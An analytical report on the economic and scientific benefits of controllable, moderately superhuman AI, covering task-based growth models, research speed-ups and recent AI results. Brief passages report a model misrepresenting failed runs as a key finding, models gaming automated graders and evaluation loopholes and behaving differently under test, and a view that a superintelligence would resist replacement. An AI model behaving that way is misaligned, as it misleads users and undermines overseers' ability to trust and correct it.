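# How competition shapes the economic and scientific benefits of advanced AI and who receives them

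## What controllable, moderately superhuman AI is and what counts as a benefit

The economics of advanced AI studies how output, research and incomes change when machines can do work that used to need skilled people. A small number of developers, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models and sell access to them. Other businesses, called adopting firms, buy that access and use the models in their own work. Developers compete with one another, and so do adopting firms, mostly for profit. They build what they expect to be profitable, which may not be what would do the most good.

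How much good AI can do depends on the kind of AI. The term covers both a chatbot that drafts emails and a hypothetical machine that outthinks all of humanity, and an estimate of the benefits of one doesn't apply to the other. Controllable, moderately superhuman AI falls between these two. It beats skilled people at many tasks by a limited margin, and people can still direct, correct and stop it.

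### Two measures

That definition combines a measure of ability with a measure of control. Ability means performance compared with someone who does the task for a living, in quality, speed or cost. There is no agreed number for how large a "limited" margin can be. A workable reading is that a specialist can still follow and check the result, given time, even if they could not have produced it, or not nearly as fast. The margin also differs from task to task, so a single overall level of ability is not very informative.

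Controlling an AI system means being able to direct, correct and stop it. Directing it means giving it a goal and having it pursue that goal rather than a similar one. Correcting it means changing its behaviour after a mistake, through new instructions or retraining. Stopping it means switching it off and having it stay off.

A system's capability and its controllability can vary independently. A chess engine easily beats every human player, and anyone can stop it by closing the window it runs in. A computer worm does almost nothing better than a skilled person, yet its author cannot call it back once it has spread.

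Superintelligence is the extreme case on both measures. It would be far ahead of people at nearly everything and, on a widely held view, impossible to bring back under control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes that view. Its proponents hold that if someone activates a superintelligence before solving the alignment problem (getting an AI's goals to match what people intend), nobody will ever be able to reassert control over it or change its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the reason in his book *Superintelligence*: an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or altering its preferences. Whether or not one accepts this view, control belongs in the definition, because a forecast of what AI could do for medicine or wages assumes that people choose what the AI works on. That assumption fails for a system they cannot redirect.

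Two related terms, "Tool AI" and artificial general intelligence (AGI), are sometimes confused with controllable, moderately superhuman AI. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for Tool AI, which is superhuman at particular narrow tasks and backed by general intelligence close to the human level, and claims that such tools could supply almost everything people want from AI. Controllable, moderately superhuman AI is a wider category because it sets no limit on how general the system is, provided that its lead over people stays modest and they keep control of it. AGI refers to breadth of ability. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people work with AI, used it in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* to mean matching most human experts at most of the intellectual work that a person can do on a computer. Mollick points out that this excludes physical work, dealings with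 other people and most whole jobs, since computer work is only part of them.

### Where the systems of December 2026 stand

On some tasks, the best models have already passed skilled people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has helped solve long-open problems in mathematics. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the model beat the foundation's human baseline for action efficiency on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players explore and solve unfamiliar environments. Kamradt counted this as parity with people on that test.

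In November an Anthropic engineer asked the company's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, for a prototype operating system. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents around the clock for eight days. The system boots on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage, windows and login screen. No single programmer could do that in eight days, though the prototype would need more work before people trusted it with their files.

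Ordinary skilled work looks different. The most useful evidence on it comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described the method in October. Graders mark each piece of work against a rubric listing what they would expect from a human colleague, and the score is the share of items that the work satisfies. At 100%, Epoch would be content to hand the task over. The two leading models of that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all the work behind those scores.

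A score of 65% also does not mean that a model is about two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because it may have passed the easy items and failed the hard ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget (the amount of text they may produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do. Many human researchers have made the first mistake, but the second is a failure of judgment, which Hong and colleagues found to be the models' weakest area. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

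Epoch repeated the trial in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. None met Epoch's standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026), not even the two models at the top of its index of benchmark results.

This result is less damning than it sounds, because Epoch had removed a basic charting task from the collection before the October results came out. Epoch dropped the task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks as models master them will keep showing failure however many tasks machines have taken over. The trial does show that the same model can score very high on a benchmark and produce unacceptable office work in the same month.

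Other comparisons between tests and real work suggest the same. At the start of 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. They called the overall pattern "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at a hard task and fail at a simpler one. Forecasters have since extrapolated the benchmark trend towards tasks that take months or years. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared that trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam argued that models complete far shorter pieces of real research work than the trend implies, and that the gap has been growing. A plausible cause is that benchmark designers favour tasks a computer can mark, which are also the tidiest.

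AI is further behind on physical tasks. On November 25 the testing firm Artificial Analysis published a benchmark in which nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6.2 Astra came first. It completed 61 of its 100 attempts and could play a toy piano. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they racked five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*). Some of that gap may be due to factors other than the models. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised Astra's success rate at standing three bottles upright from five in ten to ten in ten, with no change to the model.

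The evidence on control is thinner. People routinely direct these systems, and developers can retrain a model or withdraw it, but it is less clear how well the systems follow direction. Noam Brown of OpenAI has said that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes Brown and accepts that the model solves extremely hard problems, but finds it poor at working out what its user wanted and prone to aim for whatever an automated grader would score highly. This is one commentator's verdict on a model only days old, but it describes a weakness in the first part of control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also conceded that the new models need more work before they are pleasant to work with.

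Bengio and colleagues noted that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of control than it used to be.

By these measures, the systems of December 2026 meet the definition for some tasks but not others. This report considers the benefits of a somewhat better version of them. It would improve at least as much on the tasks they do poorly as on those they do well, and it would do what its users ask more predictably.

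### Three kinds of benefit

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts the benefits of AGI into higher living standards, deeper knowledge and lower barriers to innovation. It also explains that a safety plan has to count benefits because never building AGI would avoid all of its harms but also give up all of its benefits. These categories work well for describing what people would gain, but for asking what competing firms will supply, it helps to divide the benefits by how anyone gets paid for them.

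More output is the most familiar kind of benefit. The same workers and equipment produce more or better goods and services for sale. National accounts count most of this gain because these goods and services have prices.

Faster research brings discoveries sooner, so a drug might arrive in five years instead of twelve. The effect on economic output comes later and builds up, since each result can contribute to later ones. Discoverers can patent some results and charge for their use, but others, such as mathematical theorems, earn them nothing directly, however useful they turn out to be.

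Public goods are things that one person can use without leaving less for others and that are hard to keep from people who have not paid. A system that spots a new epidemic early protects the whole city, including people who chose not to help pay for it. AI could make such systems much cheaper to run, but a lower cost does not guarantee that anyone will pay for them. The categories overlap because published knowledge, such as the theorem, is also a public good.

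Economists treat who receives a benefit as a separate question from how large it is. The same rise in output could go mostly to wages or mostly to the owners of a few companies. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists income distribution separately from growth and innovation among its nine grand challenges.

### A tool worth 100

A technology can be worth more than its maker earns from it. Suppose a developer sells farmers an AI tool that recognises crop disease from a photograph. The tool is worth 60 a year to a farmer who uses it. The developer charges 14, and serving one more farm costs it 4 in computing. Early treatment also stops the disease from spreading, which saves the neighbouring farms 44.

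The developer keeps the difference between its price and the cost of one more unit, 14 − 4 = 10. That difference is the markup. The farmer gets something worth 60 for 14, and the 46 left over is consumer surplus, the value to users beyond what they pay. The neighbours' 44 is an externality, a benefit (it can equally be a cost) that falls on people outside the decision to buy. Together:

10 + 46 + 44 = 100

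The tool's social return is its value to everyone, including its builder, which is 100 per farm. The builder's private return is the 10 per farm that it earns. Appropriability is the share of the social return that the builder can capture, which is 10% here.

This mismatch is a problem only when the developer is deciding whether to build the tool. If development costs 30 for each farm served, society would gain 70 overall but the developer would lose 20, so the developer builds something else. The private return can also exceed the social return. A trading program that earns its owner 10, of which 9 is other traders' losses because they are slower, has a private return of 10 and a social return of 1.

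Suppose a rival copies the disease tool and pushes the price down from 14 to 6, with the same farms buying it. The social return is still 100. Farmers are better off because consumer surplus rises from 46 to 54, but the markup falls to 2. A developer who expected this markup would not have built the tool if development cost even 5 per farm. By lowering prices, competition can therefore give users more of the value of existing tools but weaken the incentive to develop the next one.

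Some people who measure AI explicitly use private returns to decide what to test. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built the *GDPx* benchmark around fields where they expect spending on AI to earn the most, including chip design, law, finance and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%, so there is a lot of room for improvement even in the fields they chose. Their choice makes sense for predicting revenue, but even a rise from 12% to 100% would not show whether a model had become better at running a public health service.

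How large could the benefits of controllable, moderately superhuman AI be if people built every tool worth more than it costs? Which of those tools will firms competing for profit build, and how much of the value will go to developers, their customers and everyone else?

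## How far automated labour could raise output

Economists usually estimate the benefits with a task model, which treats production as a list of tasks that either people or machines do. The model shows why forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from barely noticeable to explosive.

### A firm choosing between people and machines

Most of the current argument is about the version that two growth economists, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford, have built. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a production function that looks like this in slightly simplified notation:

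Y = Z × (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output. Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task done, and the α's are weights for how much each task matters. Z covers other sources of productivity, such as better product quality. The key parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

When σ is below 1, every task is necessary. A restaurant with unlimited free cooking can still serve only as many dinners as its waiters can carry. Carrying plates is a weak link, a task that limits total output because other tasks cannot replace it.

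Within a single task, people and machines are interchangeable:

Yᵢ = mᵢKᵢ + hᵢLᵢ

Kᵢ is the number of machines on the task and mᵢ is how much one machine gets done. Lᵢ and hᵢ are the same for workers. If a machine costs r to rent and a worker earns w, the firm moves the task to machines once

mᵢ/r ≥ hᵢ/w

In words, it switches when a dollar spent on machines gets at least as much done as a dollar spent on wages.

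For example, a firm might pay a clerk $40 an hour to check 20 invoices, or $2 each. A machine that rents for $250 an hour and checks 100 would cost $2.50 per invoice, so the firm keeps the clerk. When a better machine can check 125 an hour for the same rent, the costs are equal and the firm switches, but it saves nothing at first. The gain comes over the following years, as machines improve. At 250 invoices an hour, each invoice costs $1, whereas a clerk working by hand would hardly have sped up.

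Jones and Tonetti assume perfect competition, so firms take prices as given and nobody earns a markup. Their model therefore excludes cases like the crop-disease tool, which is worth building but unprofitable. Its results show the gains possible when the profitable uses of AI are also the valuable ones.

### When tasks worth 30% of costs become free

With σ = 0.5 the exponents become −1, and (setting Z to 1) the production function turns into

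1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …

Output now behaves like average speed on a journey, with each task's share of costs corresponding to one stretch of road's share of the travel time. Suppose AI makes tasks worth 30% of costs free and unlimited. This is like a traveller instantly crossing a stretch that used to take 30% of the time. The trip takes 0.7 times as long, so average speed rises by a factor of 1/0.7 = 1.43, and output likewise rises by 43%.

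Output can rise further if the people who used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones. Suppose the whole 30% was wages, and the displaced workers are as good at the remaining tasks as the people already doing them. Every remaining task then gets 1/0.7 times as much labour as before, and output rises by another factor of 1.43, for a total of 1/0.7² = 2.04. More than half of the possible gain therefore depends on displaced workers moving to other work, which in real labour markets happens slowly and with some harm to the workers.

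The general formulas are (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)) if the workers stay idle and (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)) if they move, where s is the share of costs that becomes free. The results depend heavily on σ:

| Elasticity σ | Unlimited software (2% of output) | Free tasks worth 30%, workers idle | Free tasks worth 30%, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +9% | +56% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +17% | +66% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +43% | +104% |
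| 0.75 | +6% | +192% | +316% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Jones likes to use the software column as an example in talks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, told a Stanford audience in May that infinite software would make the United States just 2% richer, because software is about 2% of GDP. That result assumes an elasticity of 0.5. At 0.3, the value in the paper's March draft, the gain is under 1%.

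In the same draft's more ambitious case, AI takes over everything a remote worker could do on a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at half of all wages, or a third of GDP. Even if AI were infinitely productive at this work, output would rise by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3. But that calculation leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs, the labour there would double, and the same formula gives a rise in output of about 48%.

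Another reason not to take the 2% as a forecast is that it holds fixed the set of tasks that software does. Anyone with unlimited free software would also use it for jobs that people or older machines do now, and Jones and Tonetti's own history of automation suggests that most of the growth comes from extending automation to new tasks in this way.

The evidence for an elasticity below 1 is fairly good. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy almost always find values below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey that settles on 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These figures are ceilings for σ, because in the real economy firms can also shift tasks from people to machines. Spending on computers also points to an elasticity below 1. As computers became far cheaper, businesses bought vastly more computing power, yet the share of income that goes to computers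 fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen. Jones makes the same argument in an essay with the same title as the talk, noting that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive.

### What automation has contributed since 1950

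Jones and Tonetti also used the model to work out where past growth came from. Total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) grew by 1.2% a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023. By their accounting, people getting better at their tasks contributed almost nothing to this growth, even when combined with every other source except machines. Machines' productivity rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

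They then asked what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. In this scenario machines keep improving at their actual rate, but firms can use them only for the third or so of tasks that machines already did in 1950. At least 87% of the productivity growth disappears, because the tasks still done by people limit how much better machines can raise output. The loss is smaller for individual industries, at 57% for motor vehicles, 50% for retail and 20% for computers, partly because the freeze for those industries starts in 1987 and the lost growth has less time to build up.

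The 87% figure is less reliable than it looks. No statistical office records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half the chatbot's estimate, the measured advantage of machines over people in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the draft gives no figure for lost growth in that case.

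The lost share also depends on the elasticity. It is 57% at an elasticity of 0.1 and 134% at 0.5, and a share above 100% means that productivity would have fallen. A summary of a talk that the two gave in February, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), put automation's share of past growth at around half. The paper has also changed since March. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, describes a version with an elasticity of 0.2, which by itself would lower the 87% figure. The broad finding holds at every elasticity they tried, but it would not hold if the chatbot's estimates were far off.

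### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and therefore spending on research. They run this loop at two speeds. The March figures were preliminary, and Jones gave newer ones in a talk in May.

In the slow simulation, machines keep improving at their historical rate. Growth in income per person rises gradually from 2.0% a year to about 2.6% in the 2070s. Income is roughly 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 15% above it around 2060. Long-run results depend heavily on whether some tasks are always done by people, but in the March draft this makes no visible difference for the first 75 years.

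In the fast simulation, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, a rate at which income doubles in under six years. In the March draft, growth was 9.6% in 2040, and income became infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. Infinite income means that the equations no longer describe a real economy, since a physical limit would stop growth first. If some tasks stay human, growth eventually drops back to the rate at which people improve at them, which Jones and Tonetti guess is 0.5% a year.

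Small changes to the inputs have large effects. In the fast simulation's income chart, the last labelled point rose from 7.4 times the old trend in March to 23.5 times in May. Jones and Tonetti treat the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between. That is sensible, but the range is so wide that the choice of inputs matters more than the model.

### When growth feeds on itself

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) studies the same kind of loop, with more attention to AI research. It defines growth as explosive when the growth rate keeps rising without limit.

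A one-line equation in an appendix to Jones and Tonetti's paper shows how that can happen. In it, a technology at level X grows at the rate g × X^(Φ−1). If Φ is exactly 1, growth is steady. If Φ is less than 1, each advance makes the next one harder and growth fades, unless something else, such as a rising population, keeps it going. If Φ is more than 1, each advance speeds up the next. With Φ = 2 and growth that starts at 4% a year, the first doubling takes 12.5 years, the second about six and the third about three. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 25 years.

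Davidson and colleagues work out when a whole economy would be above that line. They model a network of research sectors, including AI software and computer hardware, in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Automation strengthens two feedback loops in this network. In the technological loop, better AI does better research on AI and on chips. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more computers, which do more work. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

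In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say that testing the condition requires only the share of national income that goes to workers and, for each technology sector, the rate at which ideas get harder to find and the share of tasks that AI has taken over. If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold is 13%. At 8%, the economy's steady growth rate would already double. Automating a task in hardware research counts for about ten times as much as automating one in producing ordinary goods.

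The best-known result is a simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Within six years it reaches a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite output. The simulation is fitted to steep recent trends in AI. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year.

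Davidson and colleagues call this calculation illustrative and back-of-the-envelope because both the six-year result and the 13% threshold assume an elasticity of exactly 1 (the bottom row of the table above). At that value there are no weak links, and making even 2% of the economy free would make output unlimited. An economist who doubts that unlimited software would have that effect has the same reason to doubt the six-year result.

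The simulation also soon moves beyond the AI this report covers, which is only modestly more capable than people, because systems that improve themselves towards a singularity would not stay at that level for long. The lower thresholds are more relevant, since they depend on how many tasks AI can do and not on how much better than people it is at them. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* similarly argues that drastic change could happen without superintelligence, over five to 20 years instead of a few months.

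### What the disagreement rests on

The evidence on computers and capital favours Jones and Tonetti on the elasticity, but that does not settle their disagreement with Davidson and colleagues, who also accept that bottlenecks are important. They explain that with an elasticity below 1, additional AI workers add less and less to output, because the tasks that only people can do limit it. They find that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to overcome this effect.

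Growth can also become explosive in Jones and Tonetti's model. In the March draft, Φ is 2.06 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one, just below the threshold for explosive growth. For the next few decades, then, the two groups disagree mainly about how quickly machines will take over tasks from people. Jones and Tonetti start from the historical pace, at which machines take over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year in the economy as a whole and about 4% in the computer industry. In Davidson and colleagues' six-year case, AI does all software research from the start.

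Critics of the weak-links argument mostly dispute that the historical pace is a good guide. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. Real research goes to bottlenecks because solving them is profitable. Jones also says in the talk that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. If one step holds up a whole industry, the firm that automates it can charge a lot, so competing firms will try to automate it.

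This seems to me the best objection to the slow simulation, but its strength depends on how much someone could earn by removing the bottleneck. A robot that could rewire old buildings would make its inventor rich, while nobody earns much by speeding up a planning office or a court.

Coey also notes that the model lumps AI research together with all other research, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up its own development. Davidson and colleagues' network can. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", a kind of labour that grows with investment in AI. This would change less than it seems to, because the model already counts an AI that does a person's task as a very productive machine. Coey's more interesting criticism is that the model only lets people and machines replace each other within a task. A nurse with a good AI adviser may get more done at the very task that was the bottleneck,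 and the model leaves this out. Coey admits that such extensions are far easier to propose than to build.

Bayesian Investor goes further and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer a weak link. If general-purpose robots match ordinary workers by about 2030, as the post predicts, things like energy supply will limit growth instead. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that is hard to automate include calming a patient with dementia at night and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor replies that machines will soon do any of these jobs that growth depends on.

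The logic holds, but the date is doubtful. No model in the November robot benchmark managed to load a washing machine, and Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 desert race that made them look imminent. The jobs that machines don't do also slow measured growth, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. As everything else gets cheaper, people spend more of their income on whatever still takes human time, so care and teaching make up a growing share of output.

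### The forecasts against the figures

Two years ago, economists were debating much smaller estimates. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, the first estimate implies about 1% more output and the second about 7%. Both predate AI agents that can do long pieces of work unaided, so they are now useful mainly as a record of what careful economists expected in 2024.

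AI adoption rose first, though it still seemed to have stalled in November 2025. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that the Census Bureau's measure of AI use, weighted by employment, had slipped to 11%. The bureau then broadened its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, so the older and newer figures are not comparable. On the new question, the share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms are well ahead, with 40.7% of those with at least 250 employees using AI, according to Willison's (2026) chart of the same survey in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

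FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports a higher figure, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product or service in September. These figures all count businesses, whereas the models use a share of tasks. A firm counts as a user in the Census survey if it used AI at all in the previous two weeks, so AI could easily be doing only a few per cent of the work when 24.6% of businesses use it. Comparing that 24.6% with the 13% threshold therefore cannot show whether the explosion has begun.

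The effect on productivity is harder to find. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* noted that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on the benchmark while the economic effects of AI remained muted. The gap between benchmarks and real work explains part of this. Weak links would also produce this pattern, because a firm that automates writing a report but still waits a week for someone to approve it gains very little.

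Delay is normal with technologies of this kind. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Steam engines added only 0.2% a year to productivity growth for 20 years, and then 0.38% for another 20. Weak productivity figures in 2026 therefore fit both the slow simulation and the early years of a much larger change. They do count against the fast simulation as a description of the present. It starts in 2020 with growth above 4% a year, and American income per person grew much more slowly than that up to 2025, apart from the rebound after the pandemic.

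Company profits show little effect from AI so far. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey from August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This figure is hard to interpret because once every firm in an industry buys the same AI, competition forces them to pass most of the savings on to customers. Productivity can therefore rise while profits stay flat, and the sellers of AI may do well whether or not the firms that buy it become more profitable.

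The sellers have done better than most forecasters expected. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, had expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it passed that level by July. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected models to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

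This record is a reason to expect machines to take over tasks faster than the 2% a year in the slow simulation. It is much weaker evidence about the elasticity, because benchmark scores and AI revenue can exceed forecasts for years while the tasks still done by people hold total output close to its old path.

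## How far AI could speed up research, field by field

Bottlenecks slow research as well as production. A lab that studies aging, for example, has to wait for its mice to grow old even if it has unlimited free computing. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University (a different economist from Charles Jones) adapted the task model to research. He uses it to calculate how much faster a team with a fixed budget would progress if its machines got better or took over more of the work. The team's goal can be as narrow as finding the structure of one protein or as broad as raising life expectancy, so the answer can differ greatly between fields.

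### A formula for the rate of progress

In slightly simplified notation, the main result is:

rate of progress = A × D / (γ × (r/M)^b + (1 − γ) × (w/H)^b)^(1/b)

D is the research budget, and γ is the share of research tasks that machines do, where machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. As before, r is the rent of a machine and w is a worker's wage. M and H are the amounts of work that a machine and a worker get done, so r/M and w/H are the prices of one unit of machine work and human work. A covers everything else, including how hard new ideas have become to find. The exponent b sets the strength of the bottlenecks. It equals 1 minus the elasticity of substitution, so b is 0.5 at the elasticity of 0.5 that Benjamin Jones mostly uses.

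The two terms inside the brackets are in the same proportion as spending on machines and spending on people. Wages make up about two-thirds of research spending in American and OECD figures, which leaves a third for everything else. Now suppose machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. The price r/M drops to zero, the machine term disappears, and the bracket shrinks to two-thirds of its old size. With b = 0.5, the outer exponent is 2, so progress speeds up by a factor of

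(1 / (2/3))² = 2.25

As in the production model, half of this effect (a factor of 1.5) depends on moving resources to the remaining tasks. Here, that means spending the freed third of the budget on people.

Even 2.25 is too high, because the non-wage third also pays for buildings, electricity and particle accelerators. If AI is infinitely productive but can do only half of the non-wage tasks, the same calculation gives (6/5)² = 1.44. Applied to the whole economy, a 44% speed-up would raise productivity growth from 1.8% a year to 2.6%. After 150 years at that rate, people would be about 50 times as rich as they are today.

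### Taking over more of the tasks

Much larger gains are possible when AI takes over work that people do now. Benjamin Jones's main example assumes that machines already do half of all research tasks. If AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, the human term falls from two-thirds of the original bracket to a half, and infinitely productive machines would make progress (1/0.5)² = 4 times as fast. If AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, the human term falls to a fifteenth, and the maximum speedup rises to 15² = 225 times.

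These ceilings assume infinite productivity, which no real machine has. The same formula also gives results for more ordinary machines:

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Machines as productive as now | Machines 10 times as productive | Infinitely productive machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |

For moderately superhuman AI, the middle column is a better guide than the last. It isn't a firm upper limit, because productivity here means work done per dollar. An AI only slightly better than a good chemist could be a hundred times as productive if it is cheap enough to run.

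Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. Reaching that speed requires automating at least about half of the tasks people now do, however capable the machines are. If AI takes over 80% of those tasks, machines about ten times as productive as today's are enough.

The calculation leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. A firm that gets more discoveries per dollar will probably spend more on research, while the model holds the budget fixed. But new ideas tend to get harder to find as a field advances, so the initial speedup would partly fade.

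### How reliable the bottleneck estimate is

The value of b comes mainly from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They fitted a similar equation to hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found bottlenecks in all of them, with a b of about 0.5 in the median field. However, they estimated b from differences among the people doing the research. A careless team member can spoil a paper in ways that replacing some of a laboratory's staff with software would not, so the estimate may not apply to AI.

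Other evidence suggests a similar value. Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science for how the speed of a system depends on the speed of its parts, has the same form as the model with b = 0.5. Running regressions is one of economists' main tasks, and a computer can finish a large one in a minute that would take a lifetime by hand, but the understanding of economies has not advanced at anything like that pace. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, did one important step of drug design far better than people could, but did not speed up drug design as a whole very much.

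Each of these tools does only one task. General-purpose AI could move on to whichever task is now the slowest, or make some tasks unnecessary, for example by replacing an animal experiment with a simulation. Past experience is therefore useful for predicting what happens when AI improves a few tasks, but much less useful for predicting how many tasks it will eventually improve.

The ceilings also depend heavily on b. The ceilings of 4 and 225 rise to 8 and 3,375 if bottlenecks are weaker (b = 1/3) and fall to 2.8 and 58 if they are stronger (b = 2/3). Benjamin Jones proposes measuring b separately in each field by varying how well individual tasks are done and observing the effect on the final result. Until someone does that for AI, the ranking of fields is more reliable than the estimated ceilings.

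### Mathematics, where checking is almost free

The model predicts the biggest gains in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work, and mathematics in 2026 fits that prediction well. In October, an internal Claude model found the core of a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, with no human input. Anthropic published the result in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that no such algorithm exists. OpenAI's AI had also refuted the hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), reports that a formal version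 of this proof also passed computer checks.

In mathematics, checking proofs matters as much as having ideas for them. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language, so an AI can be useful even if most of its attempts fail. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and the checker identifies it without taking up any mathematician's time.

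Checking old proofs has also become much faster. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math described how dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, turned the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into a form that a computer could check. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents took 24 days and found mostly minor errors in it.

None of this shows how much faster mathematics as a whole is moving. People had posed the famous problems long before, so the AI did not have to decide which questions were worth asking. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem is important. The 3-SAT result also created new work, because many results in computer science relied on the hypothesis it refuted. As AI does more of the proving, the pace of mathematics will depend more on choosing questions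 and making sense of the answers.

### A century of biology in a decade

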